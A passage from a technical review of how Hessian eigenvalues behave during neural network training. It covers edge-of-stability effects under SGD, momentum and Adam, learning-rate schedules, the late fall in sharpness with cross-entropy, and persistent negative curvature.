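| Convolutional | about 202 | – | about 131 |

In the fully connected network, the gap between the full-batch and SGD plateaus was proportional to the batch size to the power −1.27, while the theory predicts −1. The noise variance scaled with a power of −1.21, so the gap and the noise fell at similar rates as the batch size grew. This supports the role of noise more than the formula's exact values. The predicted size of the gap is sensitive to the measurement of p, so the main comparison rescaled the prediction to match the measured gap at a batch size of 50.

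The derivation assumes that only one eigenvalue is near the limit and that p, q and the noise strength stay constant. It also doesn't predict slower sharpening, because to first order the noise averages to zero and the sharpness rises as fast as in full-batch training. The slowdown that Agarwala and Pennington calculate comes from terms with higher powers of the learning rate. Both effects could occur, the slowdown while the sharpness is rising and the effect derived here once it plateaus.

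### Momentum can lower the plateau

In full-batch training, momentum allows higher curvature. With small batches it does the opposite, as Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found with image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For a learning rate of 0.004 and momentum β = 0.9, their formulas give these plateaus for the batch sharpness:

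| Optimiser | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| SGD without momentum | 500 | 500 |
| Ordinary momentum | 2(1 − β)/η = 50 | 2(1 + β)/η = 950 |
| Nesterov momentum | 2(1 − β)/η = 50 | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)) ≈ 339 |

On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, "small" meant batches of up to about 16. At intermediate sizes, the plateau rose gradually with batch size, and much practical training on CIFAR-10 uses batches in this range. Lee and Lee used batches of 4,096, which were large enough for the full-batch rules to apply. This helps explain why the sharpness in their runs followed those rules.

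Momentum repeats each gradient in later steps, giving it a total weight of 1/(1 − β), or 10 when β = 0.9. When the parameters jump back and forth across a valley, successive gradients have opposite signs and partly cancel, so momentum helps stabilise training. Noise from random differences between batches does not alternate in this way, so it accumulates.

For a single weight whose curvature has mean a and variance s² across batches, Andreyev and colleagues derive a limit that combines both effects:

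1/η_max = a/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2a(1 − β))

In the two-example loss, a is 11 and s² is 81. Momentum of 0.9 raises the full-batch limit on the learning rate from 0.182 to 0.345, but lowers the limit for one-example batches from 0.109 to 0.025.

In a run with batches of 16, they again intervened during training by raising β from 0.9 to 0.95, raising the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.0067, or reducing the batch size. Each change caused a spike in the loss, after which the batch sharpness settled at a lower level. Reducing the batch size does not immediately change the full-data λmax, so λmax cannot explain why training suddenly becomes unstable in that case.

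With small batches, SGD with learning rate η and momentum β levelled off at about the same λmax as plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − β). The two runs still took different paths, so levelling off at a similar λmax does not mean that two runs have reached the same weights.

### Which quantity governs stability

The papers agree that λmax alone does not determine stability under SGD, but they disagree about what does, partly because they define "stable" differently. Andreyev and Beneventano ask whether a step lowers the loss on the batch that produced it. Cai and colleagues ask whether the average squared displacement of the weights stays bounded over many random batches, after removing directions of negative curvature. Their criterion depends on both the average Hessian and how the Hessian varies between batches.

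The two-example loss distinguishes these criteria, as well as two definitions of batch sharpness. In the momentum paper, Andreyev and colleagues use a different formula, which calculates the ratio g_BᵀH_B g_B/‖g_B‖² for each batch and then averages the ratios, so batches with large gradients no longer get more weight.

| Quantity | Value to compare with 2/η | Implied limit on η |
|---|---|---|
| Full-data λmax | 11 | 0.182 |
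| Batch sharpness, ratio of averages (2024) | 19.8 | 0.101 |
| Batch sharpness, average of ratios (2026) | 11 | 0.182 |
| Bounded squared displacement | 18.4 | 0.109 |

At a learning rate of 0.105, the 2024 version of batch sharpness is above 2/η, but the average of w² still shrinks by about 8% per step. At 0.15, the 2026 version is below 2/η, but training diverges. Two examples with such different sharpness are an extreme case, and the definitions may not differ so clearly in real networks. Still, a published value of batch sharpness is hard to interpret without its formula. For training with momentum, Andreyev and colleagues treat batch sharpness as an empirical indicator, because they have no proof that crossing the plateau value causes instability.

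Cai and colleagues also object that batch sharpness does not reduce to the original definition of the edge of stability when the batch is the whole dataset. In that case, batch sharpness is the curvature along the gradient, which is lower than λmax unless the gradient points in the sharpest direction. This objection matters for the definition but is weak evidence against batch sharpness, since Litman's argument for full-batch training also implies that the curvature along the step is what approaches 2/η.

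The disagreement with Agarwala and Pennington is more substantial. Their limit depends on the whole spectrum, and their best runs settled below it, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano report that SGD typically hovers at the threshold. Lee and Jang's *A new characterization of the edge of stability* proposes another measure, which accounts for the interaction between batch gradients and the loss. Liao and colleagues say this measure identifies when SGD begins to oscillate, but Andreyev and Beneventano's quadratic example shows that noise alone can cause oscillation.

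The mid-training interventions make batch sharpness the best-supported indicator for small image classifiers trained without momentum, but they do not show that it is the exact stability limit.

### Adaptive optimisers and the rescaled Hessian

Adam's stability depends on the rescaled Hessian P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), where P holds the divisors that Adam applies to each weight's step. The reason is easiest to see without momentum, when the step is

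w → w − ηP⁻¹∇L

As long as P changes slowly, this is plain gradient descent in the coordinates z = P^(1/2)w, and the Hessian in those coordinates is the rescaled Hessian.

For Adam with momentum β₁ and weight decay γ, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, Kalra and colleagues give the full-batch threshold as

(2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

With β₁ = 0.9, η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, this threshold is 37,998, compared with 38,000 without weight decay. Cai and colleagues cite 2022 work by Cohen and colleagues, which found that the rescaled sharpness levels off at such a threshold under full-batch Adam and a similar optimiser, RMSProp.

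The ordinary λmax can keep rising while the rescaled one stays flat, because Adam's divisors can rise too. If a single weight oscillates around a minimum with typical displacement x, and the loss there has curvature λ, its gradient is typically about λx, and so is Adam's divisor. The rescaled curvature is then λ/(λx) = 1/x, which does not depend on λ. At the threshold of 38,000, x is about 0.000026 whether λ is 1 or 1,000. In this example, Adam therefore limits the size of the oscillation but not the curvature.

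In a real network, gradients from many directions contribute to each divisor, so the cancellation is only partial. If the gradients shrink as the network fits its data, the divisors also shrink, and the rescaled sharpness can rise even while λmax stays constant. A plateau in one eigenvalue is therefore weak evidence of a plateau in the other.

### Warm-up, constant rates and decay

Many training runs start with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero, and end with a decay. Under full-batch gradient descent, a warm-up from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the stability limit from 2,000 to 200 and can push the sharpness down with it. The sharpness can then hover near 200 while the learning rate stays at 0.01. A decay to 0.001 raises the limit back to 2,000, which can end the plateau, as it did when Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate mid-run.

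Kalra and colleagues observed this sequence in small language models trained with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. Warm-up lowered the rescaled sharpness, which then stayed near its threshold while the learning rate was constant and rose again as the learning rate decayed.

Decay can also create a plateau, because smaller steps change the weights more slowly. In the earlier full-batch example, the sharpness rises by ηp per step when there is no oscillation, with p = 10. Suppose it is at 200 when the learning rate changes:

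| New learning rate | New limit | Rise over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 400 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 1 |

In the last row, the sharpness changes by only 0.5% in 1,000 steps, so many tests would classify it as stable, even though it is at a hundredth of its limit and still tends to rise by the same amount per unit of learning rate. Plotting the sharpness against the sum of the learning rates, instead of the number of steps, would show that it is still rising in plateaus like this one.

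Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, looked for the effect of learning-rate decay in published language models. They added random noise to the models' weights at successive points in training and measured how much their predictions changed. For Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, this measure stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate began to fall.

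The timing suggests that decay caused the rise, although Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved this. The measure uses random noise that perturbs the weights in all directions, so it reflects total curvature more than λmax. They checked it against the true sharpness only in a model with 14 million weights.

### Evidence from language-model pre-training

The schedule matters in larger language models, where the learning rate is never constant for long. Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness, which estimates curvature along the optimiser's step, at saved checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. The learning rate rose for 2,000 steps, then fell through most of the first stage of training, on 4 trillion tokens (pieces of text). It fell to zero in a second stage, on 50 billion tokens of more specialised text. Critical sharpness dropped quickly at the start, then rose through the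 rest of both stages. Kalra and colleagues conclude that progressive sharpening persists in models of this size, but critical sharpness can differ greatly from the largest eigenvalue.

Cai and colleagues tested more directly whether language models train at the edge of stability. At each checkpoint, they replaced the loss on every batch with its quadratic approximation and added enough positive curvature to cancel the most negative eigenvalue. They then simulated training at a range of learning rates. A checkpoint is at the edge if the simulation stays bounded at the actual learning rate but diverges just above it. They also checked the method on image classifiers, using ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 trained by SGD on CIFAR-10. Most checkpoints in the middle of training were at the edge.

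Cai and colleagues' main experiments covered more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW runs, on models with 43 million to 787 million weights. Many checkpoints were at the edge of stability, but small batches often kept training away from it. In one comparison, runs with batches of 512 and 1,024 spent much of the constant-rate phase at the edge, while runs with batches below a certain size stayed stable at every simulated learning rate after the early phase. This seems to conflict with Andreyev and Beneventano's finding that SGD reaches its own stability threshold at all the batch sizes they tried. However, the two studies used different optimisers, data and definitions of stability, and Cai and colleagues changed the learning rate and other settings along with the batch size.

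Very high learning rates took training past the edge of stability. With a peak rate of 0.04, the simulation became unstable at about a tenth of the actual learning rate on average, and the final loss was worse than at lower peak rates.

Learning-rate decay had the opposite effect. An abrupt cut left the learning rate well below the estimated limit. In some runs the limit then fell until training returned to the edge of stability, as expected if the curvature kept rising. After a large enough cut, training stayed in the stable range for the rest of the run.

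## Why the largest eigenvalue can fall late in training

Stability limits explain why the sharpness stops rising, but not why it later drops far below them in many image classifiers while the learning rate stays the same. This late drop is typical of training with cross-entropy loss. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can keep lowering this loss by becoming more confident, and the loss has almost no curvature where predictions are confident.

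### How confidence removes curvature

Take a classifier with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and one output f, called the logit. The margin m = yf is positive when the prediction is right, and larger when the network is more confident. The correct class gets probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)), and the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, is −log p. Because dp/dm = p(1 − p), differentiating the loss twice gives

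dℓ/dm = −(1 − p)  and  d²ℓ/dm² = p(1 − p)

The second derivative with respect to f is the same, because y² = 1. This is the factor ℓ″ that weights each example in the Gauss–Newton term.

| Margin | Probability of correct class | Loss | Curvature p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.127 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

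When the margin m is large, the logistic loss and its curvature with respect to the output are both close to e^(−m), so both shrink as the margin grows. Squared error, ½(f − y)², has a curvature of 1 at every output, so fitting the data perfectly does not by itself shrink the Gauss–Newton term.

With K classes, a matrix of output curvatures replaces p(1 − p). If the correct class has probability p_t and each wrong class has the same probability p_n, the matrix's largest eigenvalue is K·p_t·p_n (*Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, 2024). For ten classes, this is 0.1 when p_t is 90% and about 0.001 when p_t is 99.9%.

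### Growing weights pull the other way

A single example's Gauss–Newton term has one nonzero eigenvalue, p(1 − p)‖∇f‖². Confidence shrinks the first factor, but networks usually become confident by enlarging their weights, which enlarges the second. The two-weight network f = w₁w₂ shows both effects. If the weights are equal and y = 1, the margin is w² and the squared gradient is 2w²:

| Each weight | Margin | p(1 − p) | Squared gradient | Gauss–Newton eigenvalue |
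|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.246 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 1.24 | 1.54 | 0.145 | 3.1 | 0.45 |
| 2.24 | 5 | 0.0066 | 10 | 0.066 |
| 3.16 | 10 | 0.000045 | 20 | 0.0009 |

The eigenvalue rises almost fourfold and then falls about 500-fold, while the squared gradient grows throughout. The residual term also shrinks, because its eigenvalues are ±(1 − p) and p approaches 1.

Granziol (2020) argues in *Flatness is a False Friend* that the largest eigenvalue must eventually fall as any feed-forward network grows more confident, because the output gradients grow polynomially with the weights while the curvature of the loss shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow. The paper's worked example, which uses a product of three weights and an exponential loss, leaves out the residual term of the Hessian. The conclusion still holds because that term contains the same exponential factor.

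*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem that λmax tends to zero as the predicted probabilities approach the labels, if the network's first and second derivatives stay bounded. That condition is hard to meet, because the probabilities reach the labels only if the outputs grow without limit, and the derivatives then usually grow too. Granziol's argument covers the case of growing derivatives, but less rigorously.

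A few difficult images can delay the fall, because the Hessian is an average over training examples. Suppose 99% of the training images have a margin of 10 and the other 1% have a margin of 0. The average of p(1 − p) is then about 0.0025, and the difficult 1% contribute 98% of it. λmax therefore collapses only once the network is confident on nearly the whole training set.

### Why there may be no minimum to settle in

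A deep classifier can lack a finite minimum for the same reason as logistic regression on perfectly separable classes. Once it classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its last layer's weights and biases by 1.1 raises every margin by 10% and lowers the loss on every image, and repeating this lowers the loss further. The class with the highest output stays the same for each image, so training accuracy stays at 100% while the weights, loss and eigenvalues keep changing.

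The eigenvalue's decline slows but does not stop. In logistic regression the loss falls like 1/t, and at large margins the curvature nearly equals the loss, so each doubling of the training time roughly halves the eigenvalue too. On a linear plot that includes the earlier peak, the eigenvalue seems to have levelled off at zero, but a logarithmic scale shows that it is still falling. In a deep network, the growing output gradients change the rate of decline.

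Weight decay restores a finite minimum by penalizing large weights. If the logit is a single weight w and y = 1, a penalty of (β/2)w² puts the minimum where 1 − p = βw. With β = 0.0001, the minimum is at w ≈ 7.2, where the curvature of the logistic loss is 0.0007. With β = 0.0005, it is at w ≈ 5.8, where the curvature is 0.0029. The stronger penalty therefore makes the minimum sharper, even without including the β that the penalty itself adds to the curvature.

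Label smoothing also restores a minimum. It sets the target probability of the correct class to 1 − α instead of 1 and gives the remaining α to the other classes, so confidence beyond 1 − α raises the loss. With two classes and α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, where the curvature is 0.09. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) proves that if the network can fit these margins exactly, the minima are the same as those of squared error with the margins as targets. At those minima, the sharpness of the two losses differs only by a constant factor. Label smoothing thus makes the end of cross-entropy training resemble training with squared error.

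### The late fall in image classifiers

Cohen and colleagues measured the two opposing factors separately. They trained a network with the logistic loss to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, and followed ten of the training images. Near the end of training, the margins of all ten rose and their values of p(1 − p) fell. The fall in p(1 − p) outweighed the continuing growth of the output gradients, so λmax fell. A network trained on all ten classes behaved the same way. Cohen and colleagues point out that gradient descent can easily raise all these margins by scaling up the last layer.

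The fall also occurs under SGD. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) reports runs of fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 512. Sharpness followed similar curves with cross-entropy and squared error, except that with cross-entropy it rose near convergence and then dropped abruptly.

Stronger evidence for the cause comes from an experiment that changed only the labels. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) describes a VGG11 with batch normalisation, trained on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the data) by SGD with batches of 128. With ordinary labels, the outputs kept growing and the sharpness fell to zero, but with smoothed labels the sharpness levelled off at nonzero values. If the architecture or SGD noise alone caused the fall to zero, label smoothing should not have prevented it.

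The late fall can also hide an earlier period at the edge of stability. In *Convergence of optimizers implies eigenvalues filtering at equilibrium* (2025), networks trained with cross-entropy for 10,000 full-batch steps ended with their top eigenvalues well below the stability thresholds. This held for gradient descent and for three variants of sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that steers training towards flatter regions. Because the eigenvalues were measured at the end of training, they don't show whether a network never reached its threshold or reached it and then dropped below it as its predictions became confident.

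Confidence does not explain every decline. When Cohen and colleagues trained their tanh network with cross-entropy, a learning rate of 0.02 and eight images per batch, the sharpness fell through most of the run. The fall began when training accuracy was 66%, too early for large margins across the training set. Measuring the output gradients as well as λmax can help show whether confidence is responsible. It probably is if the gradients are still growing while the average p(1 − p) shrinks. Learning-rate decay is a less plausible explanation, since it raises the stability limit.

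### Training long after accuracy has settled

Two studies by Gabdullin trained image classifiers well past the usual stopping point. Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks*, trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, and ResNet20 for 1,000 epochs with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001. The LeNet runs used MNIST or SVHN digits, and their loss kept falling after accuracy had peaked. ResNet20 reached its final training accuracy of about 97% near epoch 200. This study tracked ratios between negative and positive eigenvalues, so it shows that the loss kept changing but not that λmax fell.

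In the follow-up paper, *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, Gabdullin (2025) trained a small vision transformer with AdamW on CINIC-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, after removing the images it shares with CIFAR-10. The spectrum narrowed between epochs 100 and 250, and by epoch 450 all the eigenvalues were close to zero. Training accuracy and accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed. Gabdullin estimated the spectrum from one or a few batches, which overstates λmax on average, so this bias is unlikely to have caused the drop.

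A tiny λmax does not guarantee that training will stay stable. Liu and colleagues trained several networks on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 epochs, using Adam without weight decay and mostly with full batches. In all 20 runs of a fully connected network, a vision transformer and VGG11 with and without batch normalisation, the loss eventually jumped back to about the level of random guessing, though ResNet18 was an exception.

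The jumps begin with rounding in 32-bit arithmetic. Once the correct class's logit exceeds the others by about 16, its computed gradient is exactly zero, while the gradients for the wrong classes remain slightly above zero. The gradients no longer sum to zero across the classes, as they should, so the last layer and its inputs drift in opposite directions and grow. Eventually the drift pushes the logit gap back below 16 for some examples, and the correct class's gradient becomes nonzero again. By then Adam's divisors are so small that the next step is very large.

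Liu and colleagues argue that curvature cannot cause the jumps, because λmax is near zero by this stage. That argument is weak for Adam, because the stability limit applies to the rescaled sharpness and is 38,000 at their learning rate and momentum. If all of Adam's divisors shrink to their floor of 10⁻⁸, an ordinary λmax of just 0.0004 exceeds that limit after rescaling. Their experiment is more convincing, because calculating only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the jumps. Mini-batches can also prevent them. In a VGG11 trained with batches of 256, about half the examples had a computed loss of exactly zero after a million steps, but the remaining examples kept the divisors from becoming too small.

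### Whether a flatter endpoint classifies better

In these long runs, the flattest weights were not the most accurate. Gabdullin compared the epoch with the lowest λmax against an earlier epoch, chosen because its negative eigenvalues were smallest relative to its positive ones. The accuracies are for CIFAR-10 images, after training on CINIC-10:

| Network | Epoch with lowest λmax | Accuracy | Earlier epoch | Accuracy |
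|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 1,000 | 55.4% | 300 | 56.9% |
| Small vision transformer | 900 | 56.4% | 450 | 56.8% |

The differences are too small to show that continued flattening does harm, especially for the transformer, but there is no sign that hundreds of extra epochs help.

Granziol found larger differences between runs with and without weight decay. The simplest case is logistic regression on MNIST, trained for 1,000 epochs. Its loss is convex, so the runs cannot have ended in different valleys of the same loss:

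| Weight decay | λmax | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.26 | 93.48% |
| 0.0001 | 14.17 | 94.00% |
| 0.0005 | 15.84 | 94.08% |

Deep networks trained on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs showed the same relationship. A wide residual network with 36.5 million weights exceeded 99.99% training accuracy with or without weight decay. Without weight decay, λmax was almost 30 times smaller, but validation accuracy was more than five percentage points lower. The difference in λmax was nearly a thousandfold when batch normalisation used its stored averages, as it does at test time, instead of each batch's statistics. In PreResNet-164, a deeper and narrower residual network, removing weight decay reduced validation accuracy from 77.4% to 73.1% and the square root of the sum of squared eigenvalues from 0.003 to 0.00005.

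These comparisons show that a lower λmax under cross-entropy can simply mean larger margins on the training images, which do not necessarily help on new ones. Because weight decay changes the solution in other ways too, the comparisons do not establish that sharpness improves accuracy.

Some studies find that flatter solutions perform better on test data. In *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021), flatness correlated loosely with test performance for fully connected networks trained on MNIST with SGD, but this did not hold when they were trained with Adam. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) reports an association between a tight upper bound on λmax and test performance, but its example Hessian is only 13 × 13. Both papers compare different trained solutions, whereas a late fall in λmax happens within one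 run, where scaling up the last layer can flatten the loss without changing any predicted class.

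## The smallest eigenvalue and the persistence of negative curvature

In most image classifiers that researchers have measured, the smallest eigenvalue starts clearly negative, moves most of the way to zero as the network fits its data, and then stays slightly below zero for the rest of training. The remaining negative curvature shows that training has not reached a local minimum, but late in training the size of this curvature mostly reflects how much training loss is left.

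### What a negative eigenvalue means

At a point where the gradient is zero, a short step of length s along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about ½s²λ. If λ is −0.02, a step of 0.1 in either direction lowers the loss by about 0.0001. A point with a negative eigenvalue therefore cannot be a local minimum, as the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes. It is a saddle if at least one other eigenvalue is positive. If the gradient is not zero, the point is not a minimum, whatever the sign of λmin.

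Slight negative curvature can persist because training escapes it slowly. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an eigenvalue of −0.02, the displacement along the eigenvector takes about 3,500 steps to double.

### Negative eigenvalues after long training

Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning: Singularity and Beyond*, computed every Hessian eigenvalue of small networks trained by full-batch gradient descent on 1,000 MNIST digits. A network with ten hidden units had 7,960 weights. After training, nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero, and more so in wider networks. The eigenvalues were similarly concentrated near zero in networks of 18 to 434 weights that separated two Gaussian clusters, where the gradient norm ended at around 0.0001. Some small negative eigenvalues remained after training, and the gradient was not exactly zero, so they concluded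 that training had not strictly reached a critical point (a point with zero gradient).

In the 2017 follow-up, Sagun and colleagues compared networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units, again on 1,000 MNIST digits. Small negative eigenvalues again remained after long training. They made up about the same share of the spectrum at each width, so wider networks had more of them. They also remained in a convolutional network, with batches of 10 and of 512. Sagun and colleagues suggest that reaching a local minimum might take exponentially long, and that such fine detail matters little for test performance.

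Negative eigenvalues also persist in larger networks. In *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), Papyan found them in a VGG11 with 28 million weights after hundreds of epochs. Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, because he had cut the learning rate twice and chosen its initial value from 100 candidates. *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) examines a ResNet-56 that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, with a training loss of 0.00092. The loss still fell along the direction of strongest negative curvature, although that curvature was more than 100 times weaker than the strongest positive curvature.

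### Why negative curvature shrinks with the loss

Any negative eigenvalue must come from the residual term, which weights each example by ℓ′, the slope of its loss with respect to the output. Suppose that the curvature of the network's output along any direction is at most C in magnitude. Since the Gauss–Newton term cannot be negative,

λmin ≥ −C · (1/N) Σᵢ |ℓᵢ′|

For the logistic loss, |ℓ′| is 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This is never more than the example's loss, −log p, so λmin ≥ −C·L. With more than two classes, the bound is −2C·L. For squared error, |ℓ′| is the size of the error, whose average is at most √(2L), so λmin ≥ −C√(2L). At a training loss of 0.0001, λmin is therefore at least −0.0001C with the logistic loss and about −0.014C with squared error. C can change as the weights grow, so the bound for a given loss can change during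 training.

Wei and Schwab (2019), in *How Noise Affects the Hessian Spectrum in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, predict a more exact relationship. They picture the end of training as a valley whose floor consists entirely of minima, with walls that are steeper in some places than in others. A simple case is

L = ½x²(10 − z²)

where x is the position across the valley, z is the position along it, and z stays between −3 and 3. On the floor at x = 0 and z = 0, the loss is zero and the eigenvalues are 10 and 0. The noise in SGD keeps the weights slightly up the wall. At x = 0.1 and z = 0, the loss is 0.05 and the eigenvalues are 10 and −0.01. Halving x divides both the loss and the negative eigenvalue by four. The negative eigenvalue appears because moving along the valley leads to gentler walls, even though there is no saddle nearby.

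They tested the prediction on a network with one hidden layer and 6,220 weights, trained on 500 MNIST digits. They used label smoothing so that a finite minimum would exist. They first ran gradient descent for 10,000 epochs to bring the network close to a minimum, then continued training with learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1 and batch sizes between 5 and 250. Each combination settled at a different training loss. The sum of the negative eigenvalues was almost exactly proportional to that loss, with a slope of about −40.

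All these runs started from the same minimum, so they establish the relationship for one valley in one small network. The quantity measured was also the sum of the negative eigenvalues, which need not be proportional to λmin. Exact proportionality also depends on the valley's shape. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) uses the loss (x² + y² − 1)², whose minima form a circle of radius 1, to show that a direction can be flat at a minimum but curved nearby. At a distance r from the centre, the curvature along the circle is 4(r² − 1). The loss is about 0.0004 at both r = 0.99 and r = 1.01, but λmin is −0.08 at the first and +0.08 at the second. In this valley, the size of λmin is proportional to the square root of the loss, and its sign is negative inside the circle and positive outside it.

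### How much the loss can fall along negative directions

Alain and colleagues tracked the extreme eigenvalues of a LeNet with 3.3 million weights, trained with RMSProp and batches of 32 images. The largest eigenvalues eventually levelled off on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. λmin behaved differently on the two datasets, so a plateau in λmax does not imply one in λmin.

The direction of most negative curvature also changed during training. Alain and colleagues took the eigenvector for λmin at step 2,500 and measured the curvature along that fixed direction throughout 10,000 steps of training. It was negative at step 2,500 but positive at many other steps. A steady λmin can therefore come from a series of directions, each with negative curvature for only part of training. By contrast, the curvature along each of the top eigenvectors from steps 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 followed the trend of λmax.

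Alain and colleagues searched along each Hessian eigenvector they had computed for the step that lowered the loss most. The largest reductions came from directions of negative curvature, but there were far more positive directions, so these offered more in total. As training went on, the possible reduction shrank along positive directions but stayed about the same along negative ones. Alain and colleagues conclude that current optimisers make poor use of negative curvature.

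The best step size along directions of positive curvature was close to 1/λ, as on a quadratic, but along directions of negative curvature it was much larger than 1/|λ| and seemed unrelated to the eigenvalue. The quadratic approximation broke down quickly along the negative directions, so λmin describes the loss only very close to the current weights.

These results come from one architecture and one optimiser, and the line searches used only MNIST. The computed eigenvectors cover less than 0.01% of the spectrum, and the loss reduction along each was measured separately, so the reductions cannot simply be added together. The eigenvectors were calculated on a fixed 5% of the training images, after a check that the ten largest and ten smallest eigenvalues were close to those of the full set. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the reduction along any direction cannot exceed the remaining loss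 and must eventually shrink if the loss approaches zero.

### Whether λmin adds anything to the loss curve

When the training loss is close to zero, λmin adds little information beyond the loss. The bounds above imply that λmin is also close to zero unless C is very large, and in Wei and Schwab's experiment the loss alone was enough to predict the sum of the negative eigenvalues. The ResNet-56 had a loss of 0.00092, so following its negative curvature could reduce the loss by at most that amount.

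λmin is more informative when the loss is flat but still high. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) gives an example from outside image classification, in which the loss stays on a plateau before dropping. At a representative point on the plateau in one setting, λmax was about 2.8 and λmin about −0.005. After convergence, λmin was about +0.0001. The sign changed in the same way in every setting tested. On the plateau, the negative eigenvalue revealed a way down that the flat loss curve did not show.

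In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) also linked high loss with negative curvature. In a small network with one hidden layer, the distribution of Hessian eigenvalues was shifted further towards negative values at critical points with higher error. They argue that high-error saddles are a serious obstacle because they can hold up training for a long time.

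The loss value is needed to tell a temporary plateau from a finished run, because both can have a negative λmin. Comparing the magnitudes of λmin and λmax does not distinguish them either. λmax was about 560 times as large as |λmin| at the plateau point above, and more than 100 times as large in the fully trained ResNet-56.

### Why near-zero eigenvalues remain at a minimum

The textbook test for a minimum requires a zero gradient and all positive eigenvalues, which is too strict for most neural networks. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and bias that feed into a hidden neuron by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the output unchanged. The loss is constant along this path, so at any critical point each hidden neuron contributes a zero eigenvalue. Without weight decay (a penalty on large weights), λmin therefore cannot be positive at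 an exact minimum. If a measured λmin is positive, the loss may include weight decay, the gradient may not be zero, or the estimate may be wrong.

Having more weights than training constraints adds many more flat directions. At a perfect fit with squared error, the Hessian's rank is at most the number of training examples times the number of outputs. For a network the size of Papyan's VGG11, with 50,000 images and ten classes, that limit is 500,000, so at least 98% of the 28 million eigenvalues would be exactly zero. Uninformative inputs also add flat directions. For example, if a pixel is black in every image, changing the weights attached to it doesn't affect the training loss.

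Kühn and Rosenow trace most of the near-zero eigenvalues to symmetries that activation functions disturb only slightly. They trained a 410,880-weight ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units each on CIFAR-10, then compared it with a copy without activation functions. The copy's output depends only on the product of its three weight matrices. About 93% of the directions in weight space leave its predicted probabilities unchanged for any input.

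Before training, they had rescaled the images so that 100 input directions carried most of the variation. Adding a constant to all ten outputs doesn't change the result of the softmax function, so ten classes give only nine effective outputs for each input direction. The copy should therefore have 900 directions of high curvature. In the ReLU network, apart from nine outliers, the 900 directions of greatest curvature barely overlapped with the copy's flat space. The next directions lay almost entirely within that space. Kühn and Rosenow computed only the top 5,000 eigenvectors, but these covered 95% of the copy's high-curvature directions, so the remaining 400,000 or so must be mostly flat in the copy too. The separation was less clear without the rescaling.

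*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* found that the share of flat directions rose with network width and fell with the number of classes. Both trends held at every threshold tested for counting a direction as flat.

A λmin near zero is not enough to establish that training has reached a minimum, although requiring a positive λmin would be too strict. The loss L = w³ has zero gradient and zero curvature at w = 0, but this point is not a minimum because the loss is lower for any negative w. A wide network can also have a λmin near zero at random initialisation. The threshold for "near zero" depends on the scale of the loss, because multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies every eigenvalue by 100 without moving any minimum.

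### Measurement error and claims about saddle points

The sign of an eigenvalue near zero is hard to measure because common errors bias the estimate in opposite directions. Stopping an iterative method early makes the estimate of λmin too high, while using a single batch makes it too low on average. *Marginals Before Conditionals* used 50 power iterations and batches of 512, so both errors could affect its final estimate of +0.0001.

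The most negative direction varies especially strongly between batches. Cai and colleagues ran Lanczos iteration on the Adam-rescaled Hessian of a language model at one checkpoint, for each of ten batches. The top eigenvectors were similar across batches, but the bottom ones were nearly orthogonal. Most of the negative curvature in a single batch can therefore be specific to that batch.

Their alternative draws a new batch at every step. It adds a trial amount of positive curvature c to the Hessian and repeatedly updates a vector x:

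x → x − η(H_B + cI)x

Here H_B is the Hessian of the current batch and I is the identity matrix. If c is too small to cancel the negative curvature, x grows on average. The method finds c by bisection, raising it when x grows past a cutoff and lowering it otherwise, and then uses −c as its estimate of λmin. Because c never quite reaches zero, this estimate is always at least slightly negative, so the method can detect substantial negative curvature but cannot confirm that there is none.

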